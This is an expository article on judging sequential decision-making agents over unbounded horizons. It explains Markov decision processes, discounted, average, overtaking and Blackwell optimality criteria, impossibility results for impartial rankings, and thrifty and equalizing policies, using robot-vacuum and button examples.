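# Judging an AI agent over an unbounded future when its policy is specified stage by stage

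## What does it mean to specify an agent stage by stage and judge it over an endless future?

Sequential decision theory is the study of agents that act many times, where each action can change what later actions can achieve. The agent may be a person, a firm, a robot or a program. We usually describe an agent by a rule for what it does at each decision point, but the people who rely on it mostly care how its whole run of behaviour turns out, and that run may have no fixed end. An agent can take the better option at every point and still produce a run that nobody would accept, as a simple example with one button shows.

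### A small agent and its vocabulary

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner wakes once an hour. Each waking is a *stage*, a point at which the agent observes, acts and may receive a reward. The robot observes the *state* of its battery, full or low, and then either cleans or returns to its dock. A *reward* is a number that the designer assigns to what happens at a stage, here the share of the floor the robot cleans. Cleaning on a full battery earns 1 and leaves the battery full with probability 0.7 and low with probability 0.3. Cleaning on a low battery earns 0.4 and leaves the battery low. Docking earns 0 and leaves the battery full at the next stage.

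Those lines define a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities may depend on the present state and action but on nothing earlier. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) uses the same model for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour from rewards, but calls a stage a "decision epoch".

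A *history* is the record so far: the first state, then each action and the state that followed it. "Full, clean, low, dock, full" is a history two hours long. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its odds of each action, after every possible finite history. "Clean when full, dock when low" is a policy that uses only the latest state. "Dock after every third cleaning" needs more of the record. A policy can also leave something to chance, for instance by docking on a low battery nine times out of ten and cleaning the tenth time. (Dewanto and Gallagher use the word more narrowly, for rules that look at the present state and perhaps the clock.)

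Nobody can write out a policy for an endless run as a table, because there are infinitely many finite histories, but a short rule can cover them all. In *A Course in Game Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) describe policies, which game theorists call strategies, as machines. Each machine has a set of internal states, a starting state, an action for each state, and a rule for moving between states based on what just happened. One of their examples needs only two states to specify behaviour at every stage of an endless game. It cooperates until someone fails to, and then never cooperates again. The book also includes an exercise to show that some strategies need infinitely many internal states.

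All of this is *stage-by-stage specification*, meaning that it describes only single stages or finite histories. Requirements on an agent can also take this form, as in "Never clean on a low battery," which applies to each stage separately. But "Keep the floor clean in the long run" is not a stage-by-stage requirement, so someone who wants that result has to work out which stage-by-stage rules, if any, will produce it.

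### When does the run end?

*Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, sorts agents by how far ahead they plan. A doctor who has time for one test before treating a patient plans for two stages. An agent travelling to a location may not know how many steps it will need, but it does not plan past its arrival. The module that keeps a legged robot upright has to keep running forever, because the robot would fall over if the module stopped once the robot was balanced.

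The doctor has a *known last stage*. The traveller has an *unbounded horizon* (the textbook calls it "indefinite"), meaning that the run will end but its length isn't fixed in advance. The balancing module has an *infinite horizon*, meaning that its run is modelled as having no last stage. An unbounded horizon differs from an infinite one because every actual run has a last stage, even though there is no stage by which all runs are sure to have ended.

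When the last stage is known, the planner can start there and work backward. Suppose the owner of the vacuum cleaner will throw it away after a certain hour. In that hour docking is pointless, so the robot should clean whatever its battery level, earning 1 on a full battery or 0.4 on a low one. One hour earlier, with a low battery, cleaning twice earns 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, while docking and then cleaning earns 0 + 1 = 1, so docking is better. With a full battery at that hour, cleaning earns 1 immediately and an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82 in the final hour, for a total of 1.82. An hour before that, a robot with a low battery compares 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for cleaning with 0 + 1.82 = 1.82 for docking, and again should dock. Continuing this way gives the whole plan, which is to clean on a full battery and dock on a low one, except in the last hour, when the robot always cleans. Each hour's calculation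 uses the values for the following hour, so it cannot start without a known last hour. The planner then has to find the values for all the stages together, by some other method.

A known end makes the arithmetic easier, but in games it also changes how the players behave. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Osborne and Rubinstein use, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*, explains the effect of a known last round. The players have no future to protect in that round, so they treat it as a single game and defect. A threat to punish defection in the round before is therefore empty, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning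 applies to every earlier round. Osborne and Rubinstein state that for any finite, known number of rounds, defection throughout is the only outcome from which neither player could gain by changing strategy. In the endless game, a very wide range of outcomes, including steady cooperation, passes a similar test.

So the infinite model is attractive even for agents that will certainly stop. Rubinstein concedes that an infinite planning horizon is unrealistic but defends it as an approximation that keeps "end-points" out of the model. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* adds that few economies have a known end date, and that the backward argument fails without a last period.

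Osborne and Rubinstein agree that a model should capture what the players perceive. A finite horizon suits players who clearly see a final period coming, and an infinite one suits players who believe after each period that there will be another. They disagree about how to apply this, and their book includes both opinions, each marked with its author's initials. Rubinstein thinks that even laboratory subjects who know they will play exactly twenty rounds reason more as if the game were endless, since they are likely to ignore the last round until it is close. Osborne answers that the endless game is compatible with so many outcomes that matching one of them explains little. He adds that if people behave as though a distant fixed end did not exist, a model with such an end should predict that behaviour.

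Osborne's complaint matters outside game theory because every real agent eventually stops. If a model with a million stages and a model with no last stage lead to different advice, we have to decide which describes the agent better, and we can't settle that by calling one an approximation of the other.

An unbounded horizon and an infinite one agree exactly in one case, when the run has the same probability, 1 − γ, of ending after every stage, whatever the agent has done. The agent collects a reward *k* stages ahead only if the run survives *k* of these chances, which has probability γ^*k*. Dewanto and Gallagher state that the expected total reward of this run therefore equals the total of an endless run in which each reward is multiplied by γ for every stage of delay. The number γ is the *discount factor*. With γ = 0.99, the run lasts 100 stages on average and has no maximum length. Dewanto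 and Gallagher caution that this model may be inaccurate when the odds of ending depend on states or actions. For example, a vacuum cleaner can end its run by cleaning on a low battery and getting stranded under a sofa.

### What a policy already settles

One might suspect that a rule for single stages leaves something open about the run as a whole. As far as probabilities go, it leaves nothing open. Suppose the robot starts with a full battery, always cleans when full, and docks with probability 0.9 when low. The history "full, clean, low, dock, full" then has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, since every other step in it is certain. The same multiplication works for any finite history:

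p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₁, a₁, s₂) × …

Here p gives the odds of the first state, π is the policy, and P gives the odds of the next state.

A standard result, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, extends this to endless runs by showing that exactly one probability distribution over infinite histories agrees with all the finite products. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) writes out the defining equations for policies that depend on the present state and the stage number. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) applies the theorem to policies that use the full history, and to state spaces far more general than a battery with two levels. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (2025), which covers a computer-checkable version of the proof, gives the clearest intuition.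 Chaining the single steps gives the odds for the first two stages, then three, then any finite number, and the theorem guarantees that chaining infinitely many steps still produces a well-defined distribution. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes this as a "sequential recipe" becoming a probability law on the whole infinite history.

The theorem therefore also covers events that no finite record could show. Imagine an agent with a button that it can press once. Under one policy, it tosses a fair coin at each stage and presses on heads. The chance that it has not pressed after *N* stages is (1/2)^*N*, which approaches zero, so the agent eventually presses with probability 1. Under another policy, if the agent has not yet pressed, it presses at stage *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1)². The chance that it has not pressed after *N* stages is then (*N* + 2)/(2(*N* + 1)). This is 0.75 after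 one stage, about 0.545 after ten and about 0.505 after a hundred, and it never falls below one half. Although an agent that has not yet pressed could still do so at any stage, anyone who has the policy can calculate that the agent never presses in half of all endless runs.

It is still hard to decide how much a run is worth and to learn about a run by watching it. Adding up the rewards works for any finite history, but Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the total may be infinite for an endless one. A robot vacuum cleaner that never docks eventually earns 0.4 an hour forever, while one that docks whenever its battery is low averages about 0.77 an hour. Both totals are infinite, so they cannot show that the second robot is better, and comparing the two requires another way to value endless streams of rewards.

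Watching an agent cannot distinguish policies that differ only after the watching stops. For example, "press at stage 1,001" and "never press" produce identical records for the first thousand stages. An observer who sees only those stages cannot tell the two policies apart, though anyone who reads the rules sees the difference immediately.

### Two buttons

The button becomes a decision problem once pressing it earns a reward. At each of stages 1, 2, 3, and so on, the agent can press the button or wait, but it can press only once. Never pressing gives a reward of 0.

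In version A a press pays 1, whenever it comes.

In version B, a press at stage *t* gives a reward of 1 − (1/2)^*t*. The reward is 1/2 at the first stage, 3/4 at the second, 7/8 at the third and about 0.999 at the tenth, always rising but never reaching 1. Because the reward depends on the stage, the state must include the stage number for version B to count as a Markov decision process, so even this tiny problem has infinitely many states.

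Neither version is difficult if the agent knows its last stage. In A it can press at any stage, and in B it should press at the last. Both are also easy if the horizon is unbounded but the run has a constant chance of ending after each stage. Suppose that chance is 1 per cent, and an agent that has not pressed before the run ends gets nothing. In A the agent should press at once. In B it should wait at stage 5, where pressing yields 0.969 and waiting to press at stage 6 has an expected value of 0.99 × 0.984, or about 0.975. It should press at stage 6, where pressing yields 0.984 and waiting another stage has an expected value of 0.982.

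When the run is endless and every stage has the same weight, pressing now in version A earns 1, and so does waiting one stage and then pressing. An agent that breaks this tie by waiting at every stage never picks the worse of the two options, but it never presses, so it earns 0.

In version B the agent does not even need a tie. At stage *t*, waiting one more stage and then pressing pays more than pressing now, by

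(1 − (1/2)^(*t*+1)) − (1 − (1/2)^*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*+1).

That difference is positive at every stage, so waiting one more stage always looks better to the agent than pressing the button now. A policy that makes this choice at every stage never presses the button and earns 0, even though pressing at the first stage would have earned 1/2.

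## How can two endless streams of reward be compared?

Total reward cannot rank the robot vacuum that docks above the one that never does, because both totals are infinite. Researchers have proposed several other criteria for endless runs. These mostly agree about the two robots, but they disagree in other cases, sometimes about whether a disaster matters at all.

A policy and a starting state together determine an expected reward for every stage. The list of these expected rewards, u = (u₁, u₂, u₃, …), is the policy's *stream* from that state, and each criterion is a rule for comparing streams.

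### Total, discounted and average reward

The *total reward* of a stream is the limit of u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T as T grows. It gives every stage the same weight, so delay makes no difference. It suits problems in which the rewards eventually stop, such as version A of the button problem.

*Discounted reward* is the same sum with the discount factor γ applied:

V_γ(u) = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, with 0 ≤ γ < 1

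The discount factor γ is the same for every stage, since one that changes with delay can lead an agent to reverse its own plans. If no reward is larger than r, the discounted sum cannot exceed r/(1 − γ). *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists two effects of discounting, that the sum converges and that distant outcomes have less influence, and it treats γ as part of the objective. Changing γ can therefore change which policy is best. For a vacuum cleaner with a low battery, cleaning forever without docking is worth 0.4/(1 − γ), while docking now and on every later low battery is worth γ/((1 − γ)(1 + 0.3γ)). Docking is worth more only if γ is above 5/11, or about 0.45, so with γ = 0.4 the optimal robot runs its battery down and never docks again.

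*Average reward* is the limit of (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T)/T. It needs no γ, and it ranks the docking robot (0.77) above the other (0.4). But the limit doesn't always exist. If an agent earns 1 for one stage, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on, its running average swings between 1/3 and about 2/3 forever. Finitely additive evaluations, a kind of generalised average, do assign this stream a value. One-off rewards also don't affect the limit, so in both button problems every policy averages 0, including never pressing.

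### Early and late disasters

One stream gives a reward of 1 at every stage. Another gives −1000 at each of the first thousand stages and 1 at every stage after that, so its total falls 1,001,000 behind and never catches up. The gap between their averages over the first T stages is 1,001,000/T for T ≥ 1000, which is about 1 after a million stages and about 0.001 after a billion. This gap tends to zero, so both streams have a long-run average of 1. Any loss confined to finitely many stages, however large, likewise has no effect on the long-run average. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, calls this the standard criticism of the average.

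Discounting with γ = 0.99 penalises this early disaster heavily, giving the first stream a value of 100 and the second about −100,000. But the weight on a reward falls to about 0.00004 by stage 1,000. If the thousand bad stages start at stage 2,001 instead, they lower the stream's value by less than 0.0002, and an agent that maximises discounted reward would accept them in exchange for an extra 0.001 at the first stage. For the same gain, it would even accept a reward of −1000 at every stage from 2,001 onward, because this also lowers the value by less than 0.0002, although the stream's long-run average is then −1000.

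A designer who compares streams by their average reward can miss any disaster that ends, while one who discounts at a fixed rate can miss any disaster that comes late enough, even if it never ends.

### Comparing running totals

The *overtaking* criterion avoids both problems by comparing running totals. Let D_T = (u₁ − v₁) + … + (u_T − v_T) be the lead of stream u over stream v after T stages. Then u is at least as good as v if

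lim inf D_T ≥ 0 as T → ∞.

This means that for any margin, however small, there is a stage after which u is never behind by more than that margin. In the example of the early disaster, the undamaged stream's lead settles at 1,001,000, so that stream is better.

Overtaking also separates streams that differ much less. The streams 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 2, 0, 2, … both average 1. The steady stream's lead in total reward runs 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so it is never behind and is repeatedly ahead, which makes it strictly better under overtaking.

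The lead in total reward can alternate between two streams forever. Jonsson adapts an example from Denardo and Miller in which the agent makes a single choice at the start. One option yields 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The other yields some reward *c* and then the same stream one stage late, giving *c*, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The first option's lead is 2 − *c* after an odd number of stages and −*c* after an even number. If *c* is between 0 and 2, each option is behind half the time, so neither is at least as good as the other. The problem has only three states and no randomness, yet no policy is overtaking-optimal. Economists who study growth often settle for a weaker requirement, that no other policy overtakes the chosen one. But both options meet that requirement for every *c* between 0 and 2, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them.

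*Average overtaking*, which Arthur Veinott introduced in 1966, uses the average of the lead:

lim inf (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T)/T ≥ 0 as T → ∞.

In Jonsson's example the average lead is 1 − *c*, so the undelayed option is better when *c* is below 1 and worse when *c* is above 1. This seems right, because the other option delays a stream that averages 1 per stage by one stage, with *c* as compensation. The average lead of 1, 1, 1, … over 0, 2, 0, 2, … is 1/2.

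Jonsson also shows that there is little room for a different answer. He considers any criterion that meets five conditions:

- Raising the reward at some stage, and lowering it at none, makes a stream better.
- Swapping the rewards of two stages makes no difference.
- If u beats v whenever both are cut off at a late enough stage, then u is at least as good as v.
- Putting the same reward in front of both streams does not change their ranking.
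- Adding the same stream to both does not change it either.

A policy is *stationary* if its action depends only on the present state. Jonsson proves that, in a problem with finitely many states and actions, if a stationary policy is best among stationary policies by any such criterion, it is also best among them by average overtaking. Overtaking also meets the five conditions, but there may be no best policy under it. The average fails the first condition because it does not change when a single reward rises.

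### Letting the discount factor approach 1

One can also reach these finer comparisons from discounted reward, by letting γ rise towards 1. For a stationary policy in a finite Markov decision process, the discounted value splits into parts:

V_γ = g/(1 − γ) + h + (a remainder that vanishes as γ → 1)

Here g is the average reward, and h, the *bias*, measures how much the policy gains or loses along the way relative to that average. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the formula to a 1962 paper by David Blackwell. The stream 1, 1, 1, … is worth exactly 1/(1 − γ), so its average is 1 and its bias is 0. The stream 0, 2, 0, 2, … is worth 2γ/(1 − γ²), which equals 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 + γ). Its average is also 1, but its bias is −1/2. The first stream is worth 1/(1 + γ) more than the second, and this difference tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1, which is also the first stream's average lead.

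In 1969 Veinott turned this into a whole family of criteria, one for each n = −1, 0, 1, 2, …. A policy with value V*_γ is *n-discount optimal* if, against every other policy and from every state,

lim inf (V*_γ − V_γ)/(1 − γ)ⁿ ≥ 0 as γ → 1.

With n = −1, the formula multiplies the gap by 1 − γ, which leaves only the difference in averages. With n = 0, it uses the gap itself, so the bias breaks ties between policies with the same average. In finite problems, this gives the same optimal policies as average overtaking. Higher values of n magnify gaps that would otherwise shrink to zero. For instance, the streams 2, 0, 0, 0, … and 1, 1, 0, 0, … have the same total, but their discounted values differ by 1 − γ. With n = 0, this gap vanishes in the limit. With n = 1, the formula divides the gap by 1 − γ, which gives 1, so the first stream is better because its reward comes sooner.

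A *Blackwell-optimal* policy meets all of Veinott's criteria at once. By definition, its discounted value is at least as high as that of any other policy, from every state, for every γ between some threshold and 1. Because γ can be arbitrarily close to 1, disasters count however late they occur, and permanent shortfalls count however small they are. Timing still matters, because a reward of 1 is worth more at stage 1 than at stage 2 for every γ below 1. In version A of the button problem, a Blackwell-optimal agent must therefore press at once, while an agent judged by its total reward may press at any stage.

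Blackwell proved that every finite Markov decision process has such a policy, and that it can be stationary and deterministic. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) sets out the proof step by step. For a fixed stationary policy, the discounted values of the states solve a system of linear equations in which γ appears as a coefficient, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is then also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Because there are finitely many states and finitely many deterministic stationary policies, there is some γ below 1 above which no two policies' values cross. Beyond that point the ranking of the policies never changes, so whichever policy is best there stays best as γ approaches 1.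 *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the range of γ from 0 to 1 therefore splits into finitely many segments, each with one stationary policy that is optimal throughout.

The argument applies only to finite problems. Version B of the button problem, where waiting always raises the payment, has infinitely many states. The best stage at which to press is 6 if γ = 0.99, 9 if γ = 0.999 and 19 if γ = 0.999999. The best stage keeps moving later as γ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for every γ near 1.

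### How close to 1 is close enough?

Picking a high γ such as 0.99 and finding the optimal policy for it can go badly wrong, although Blackwell's theorem may seem to suggest doing so. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 that takes five stages to arrive. Suppose that either choice returns the agent to its starting point after five stages, with the 2 arriving on the fifth. Waiting for the 2 is then better if 2γ⁴ > 1, which requires a γ above 0.84. If the cycle lasts a hundred stages instead, with the 2 arriving on the last, waiting requires a γ above 0.993. In that case, an agent with γ = 0.99 always takes the 1 and earns half of what it could.

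Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor*, γ_bw, as the lowest number such that, for every discount factor γ above it, all discounted-optimal policies are Blackwell-optimal. It is 5/11 for the vacuum cleaner and about 0.993 for the hundred-stage cycle.

This threshold, γ_bw, can be higher than the discount factor from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy is always optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik say earlier authors often overlooked this distinction. In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions, X, Y and Z. X gives a reward of 1 immediately. Y gives 0, then 6, then −8. Z gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. All later rewards are 0, so the discounted values are 1 for X, 6γ − 8γ² for Y, and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² for Z. Y is best when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and X is always optimal from 1/2 upward. But at exactly γ = 3/4, Z also has a value of 1. A program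 that solves the problem at that discount factor may return Z, which is worse than X at every higher γ. So γ_bw is 3/4, even though X is optimal from 1/2 upward.

Trying several values of γ does not settle the comparison either. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the better of two policies can change any number of times as γ rises, and at any chosen values. One policy could be better at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 but worse at every γ above 0.9999.

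An upper bound on γ_bw would settle it. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive one from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the denominators of the probabilities, using a theorem on how close together two roots of a polynomial can be. The bound holds for every finite problem whose rewards and probabilities are fractions, but it is extremely loose. For the vacuum cleaner, it guarantees only that γ_bw is below 1 − 4 × 10⁻²³, while the true value is about 0.45.

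Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, have since tightened the bounds considerably, but some problems do have very high thresholds. They cite constructions with *n* states in which 1/(1 − γ_bw), roughly the number of stages that the discounted agent looks ahead, is on the order of 2^(*n*/3). With 90 states, that is about a billion stages. An agent that only needs the best average may not have to look nearly as far ahead. If the problem involves no chance and the rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, 8W*n*³ stages are enough.

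For a finite list of problems, the highest of their thresholds works for all of them, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out for sets of reasoning tasks. An endless list may have no such value. In the choice between a reward of 1 now and 2 later, lengthening the cycle moves the threshold arbitrarily close to 1, so any γ the designer picks will fail if the cycle is long enough.

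### Should an agent that runs continually discount?

Reinforcement learning researchers disagree about whether discounted reward should be the objective for an agent that is meant to keep running, such as one that routes internet packets or controls the temperature of a data centre.

Naik and colleagues make the most radical case against discounting. They argue that it fails even to define a goal for agents that use *function approximation*, as large systems do. These agents use a compact formula to cover all states, such as a neural network with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states. The optimal policy is usually defined as the one with the highest discounted value from every state, which works if the agent can have a separate rule for each state. But an agent that uses function approximation can represent only some policies. One of these may be better from one state and another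 from a second state, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

The obvious fix is to combine the values of the states into one weighted average, but this requires choosing the weights. Weighting the states by how likely the run is to start in them gives special importance to the beginning of a run that has no end. The other natural choice is to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends in it over the long run. If the present state is distributed according to these weights, so is every later state, and the expected reward at each stage is the policy's long-run average g. The discounted sum is then g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1 − γ), so the policy with the highest average maximises it whatever the discount factor γ is. Naik and colleagues conclude that the designer should maximise the average directly.

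Later critics have added practical complaints about discounting. According to *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025), an agent that discounts will fail to optimise behaviour that plays out over more than about 1/(1 − γ) stages. Discounted solutions also depend on where the run started, according to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025). In the related field of robot planning, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) call the usual discount factor arbitrary in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, and derive conditions under which it stops an agent from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot is 200 steps from its goal, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 0.5 for each stage it stands still. The total penalty is 200 for walking to the goal and unlimited for standing still forever. With γ = 0.99, however,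 the discounted penalty is about 87 for walking and 50 for standing still, so the robot never sets out.

The case for discounting is strongest when γ describes something real. Dewanto and Gallagher mention interest rates and a constant risk that somebody shuts the agent down. They are critical of artificial discount factors, but they also list mathematical advantages that hold even when γ has no such meaning. The standard way to compute values is to start with a guess for each state and repeatedly replace it with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the guess for the next state. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge. Without γ, they may never converge. The theory of discounting is also the same whether or not the agent can get permanently stuck in one part of its environment. Methods for average reward usually have to assume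 one or the other, and Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that some of the usual assumptions are very hard to verify.

The average can jump when a policy changes only slightly. Suppose a robot starts in a room where it earns 1 per stage, and if it leaves, it can never return and earns nothing. If it never leaves, it averages 1. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each stage, it averages 0, although its expected total before leaving is about a million. At γ = 0.99, the discounted value drops only from 100 to 99.99. The jump is a nuisance for a program that learns by making small adjustments, but it reflects a real difference for an owner who expects the robot to run indefinitely, because the second robot will almost certainly leave eventually and earn nothing afterward.

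Each criterion can also stand in for the other. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) seeks the best average by solving a discounted problem with a carefully chosen γ, because (1 − γ) times the best discounted value is close to the best average when γ is close to 1. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) instead converts a discounted problem into an average-reward one by sending the agent back to the start with probability 1 − γ at each step. The long-run average of the restarting process then equals (1 − γ) times the original discounted value.

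A compromise is to keep discounting but subtract the average reward from every reward before learning, as Naik and colleagues proposed in *Reward Centering* (2024). The formula V_γ = g/(1 − γ) + h + … shows why this should help. With γ = 0.999, a docking vacuum cleaner has a value of 769.4 on a full battery and 768.6 on a low one. The difference of about 0.8 guides its choices, but a learning program has to detect it in values about a thousand times as large. Subtracting the average reward removes g/(1 − γ), the large part that both values share.

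Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested this at Meta on a wider range of problems. They ran well-known discounted algorithms on 21 tasks, from simulated walking robots to Atari games, for 3 to 5 million steps per run. All the algorithms did poorly when γ was large. They also did poorly when a constant was added to every reward, which does not change which policy is best in a task that never ends. Centering the rewards improved performance in many tasks and did no harm in the rest. In earlier, smaller experiments with centering, a γ close to 1 had mainly affected how fast the agent learned. In this study it also lowered final performance, though much less than without centering, so the designer still had to tune γ.

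Discounting caused only part of the trouble. In the tasks that never returned the robot to its starting position, some algorithms got stuck in poor positions, and rare random restarts helped a great deal. Wan and colleagues also scored their agents by the average reward over the last 10,000 steps. Dewanto and Gallagher observe that researchers commonly do this, training an agent to maximise discounted reward and then judging it by undiscounted performance.

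That practice makes sense if γ is only a training setting, and Naik and colleagues do not rule out that use. Their argument is much more convincing against using γ to judge the finished agent, unless γ represents an actual interest rate or risk of shutdown. But the average is also a poor standard for an agent that can do great harm before it settles into its long-run behaviour. For example, a warehouse robot would still have an excellent average if it burned down one warehouse and then worked perfectly in the replacement.

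### Can every stage count the same?

Discounting gives a reward less weight merely because it comes later. This is especially hard to defend when the stages are generations of people and the rewards measure how well they live. Economists have therefore asked whether any ranking of endless streams can be impartial between stages. They usually start from the first two of Jonsson's conditions. Under *monotonicity*, a stream gets better if some stage improves and none gets worse. Under *anonymity*, swapping the rewards of two stages makes a stream neither better nor worse. Together, these conditions rule out more rankings than one might expect.

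Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ranking, meaning one that compares every pair of streams, can satisfy both conditions and be continuous. A ranking is continuous if a stream that is strictly better than another remains better after small enough changes to the rewards, even if the changes affect every stage at once.

Giving up continuity is not enough if the ranking is to come from a numerical score. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that no rule can assign a number to every stream so that better streams always get higher numbers and both conditions hold, even if every reward is 0 or 1.

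They assume that such scores exist and derive a contradiction. Pair the stages one-to-one with the fractions between 0 and 1. For any number *p* between 0 and 1, let the stream x(*p*) have reward 1 at the stages whose fraction is below *p* and 0 at all other stages. Let x⁺(*p*) be the same stream with one 0 changed to a 1. By monotonicity x⁺(*p*) has the higher score, which leaves a gap between the two scores. For any larger number *q*, the stream x(*q*) has 1s at infinitely many stages where x(*p*) has 0s. By anonymity, moving the extra 1 in x⁺(*p*) to one of those stages does not change its score. The resulting stream has 1s only where x(*q*) does, and x(*q*) has others as well, so x(*q*) scores higher than x⁺(*p*). The gaps for different values of *p* therefore never overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so there are at least as many fractions as numbers between 0 and 1. This is a contradiction,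 because all the fractions can be listed in a sequence and Georg Cantor proved that the numbers between 0 and 1 cannot.

Diamond's result follows from this one, because a continuous ranking would let us score each stream by the constant reward that, received in every period, is exactly as good as that stream.

The remaining option is a complete ranking with neither continuity nor scores. Mathematicians can prove that such rankings exist by using the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain infinite selections are possible without giving a rule for making them. William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed that this reliance on non-constructive methods is unavoidable. Jonsson describes Lauwers's result as showing that nobody can explicitly define a ranking that satisfies monotonicity and anonymity and compares all streams of 0s and 1s. A designer therefore could not write such a ranking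 into a program or use it to check one.

Every usable criterion therefore violates anonymity or monotonicity, or fails to rank some pairs of streams. Discounted reward scores every bounded stream but violates anonymity. Average reward violates monotonicity. Blackwell's criterion also violates anonymity, but only in breaking ties that would otherwise remain. Overtaking and average overtaking satisfy both conditions but leave some pairs unranked.

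Jonsson notes that average overtaking can compare every pair of streams that stationary policies produce in a finite Markov decision process. The same holds for policies that a machine with finitely many internal states can carry out, because the machine's state can be treated as part of the environment's state, and the combined problem is still finite. Unranked pairs can appear once a policy needs unlimited memory or the environment has infinitely many states. The agent that alternates between ever longer blocks of 1s and 0s has to keep count of those blocks, and neither overtaking nor average overtaking can rank its stream against a steady 1/2.

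## When can every single action be right and the whole policy wrong?

An agent that never presses button A earns nothing, even though waiting is never worse than pressing. The comparison between pressing and waiting must therefore leave out part of the run's value, and for total and discounted reward we can identify that part exactly.

### What an action makes possible

A fair comparison of two actions has to include what each makes possible later. Let V*(s) be the *optimal value* of state s, the least upper bound of the values that policies can obtain from there. There may be no policy that reaches this bound. In version B of the button problem, for example, V* is 1 at every stage before the press, although every policy gets less than 1.

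The *Bellman equation* relates the optimal value of a state to the optimal values of the states that can follow it:

V*(s) = sup over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V*(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and E is the expected value. "Sup" means the least upper bound, which is the maximum if there are finitely many actions. With γ = 1, the equation applies to total reward.

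Sudderth, in *Some Finitely Additive Dynamic Programming*, proves the equation in two steps. The left side can't be larger than the right, because every policy starts with some action and then continues from the next state s′, where no continuation is worth more than V*(s′). The left side can't be smaller either, because the agent can take an action within ε/2 of the best one and then follow a policy within ε/2 of the optimal value from whatever state comes next. The value of that plan is within ε of the right side, and ε can be as small as we like. Richard Bellman, in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), derived such equations from what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decisions were, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal from the state they led to.

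With γ = 0.9, the robot vacuum cleaner's optimal values are 7.874 on a full battery and 7.087 on a low one. On a low battery, docking gives 0 + 0.9 × 7.874 = 7.087, which equals V*, while cleaning gives 0.4 + 0.9 × 7.087 = 6.778. Cleaning once on a low battery therefore lowers the robot's return by 0.309, even if it acts optimally afterwards.

### Lost value and uncollected value

That 0.309 is the action's *loss*, defined in general as V*(s) − (r(s, a) + γ E V*(s′)). By the Bellman equation, the loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the action attains the maximum in that equation.

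Suppose that no reward is negative and that V*(s) is finite. We can then split the optimal value of the starting state into the first reward, the first loss, and the discounted optimal value of the next state. Splitting that last part in the same way, and repeating this for n stages under a policy π, gives

V*(s) = (expected reward so far) + (expected loss so far) + γⁿ E V*(sₙ₊₁),

where both the rewards and the losses carry their discounts. The first two terms can only grow as n increases, and neither can exceed V*(s), so both converge. The third term must then converge too. In the limit,

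V*(s) = V^π(s) + (total expected loss) + lim γⁿ E V*(sₙ₊₁).

The agent thus either collects each part of the value available at the start, loses it through a particular action, or leaves it uncollected forever. Dropping the loss term gives the inequality V*(s) ≥ V^π(s) + lim γⁿ E V*(sₙ₊₁), which the lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) derive slightly differently.

A policy is *thrifty* from state s if its total expected loss is zero. Such a policy makes no "immediate, irremediable mistakes", in the words of the notes. A policy is *equalizing* if the last term is zero, which means that the expected value still obtainable but not yet collected shrinks to zero. Neither the loss nor the uncollected value can be negative, so V^π(s) equals V*(s) only if both are zero. A policy is therefore optimal if and only if it is thrifty and equalizing.

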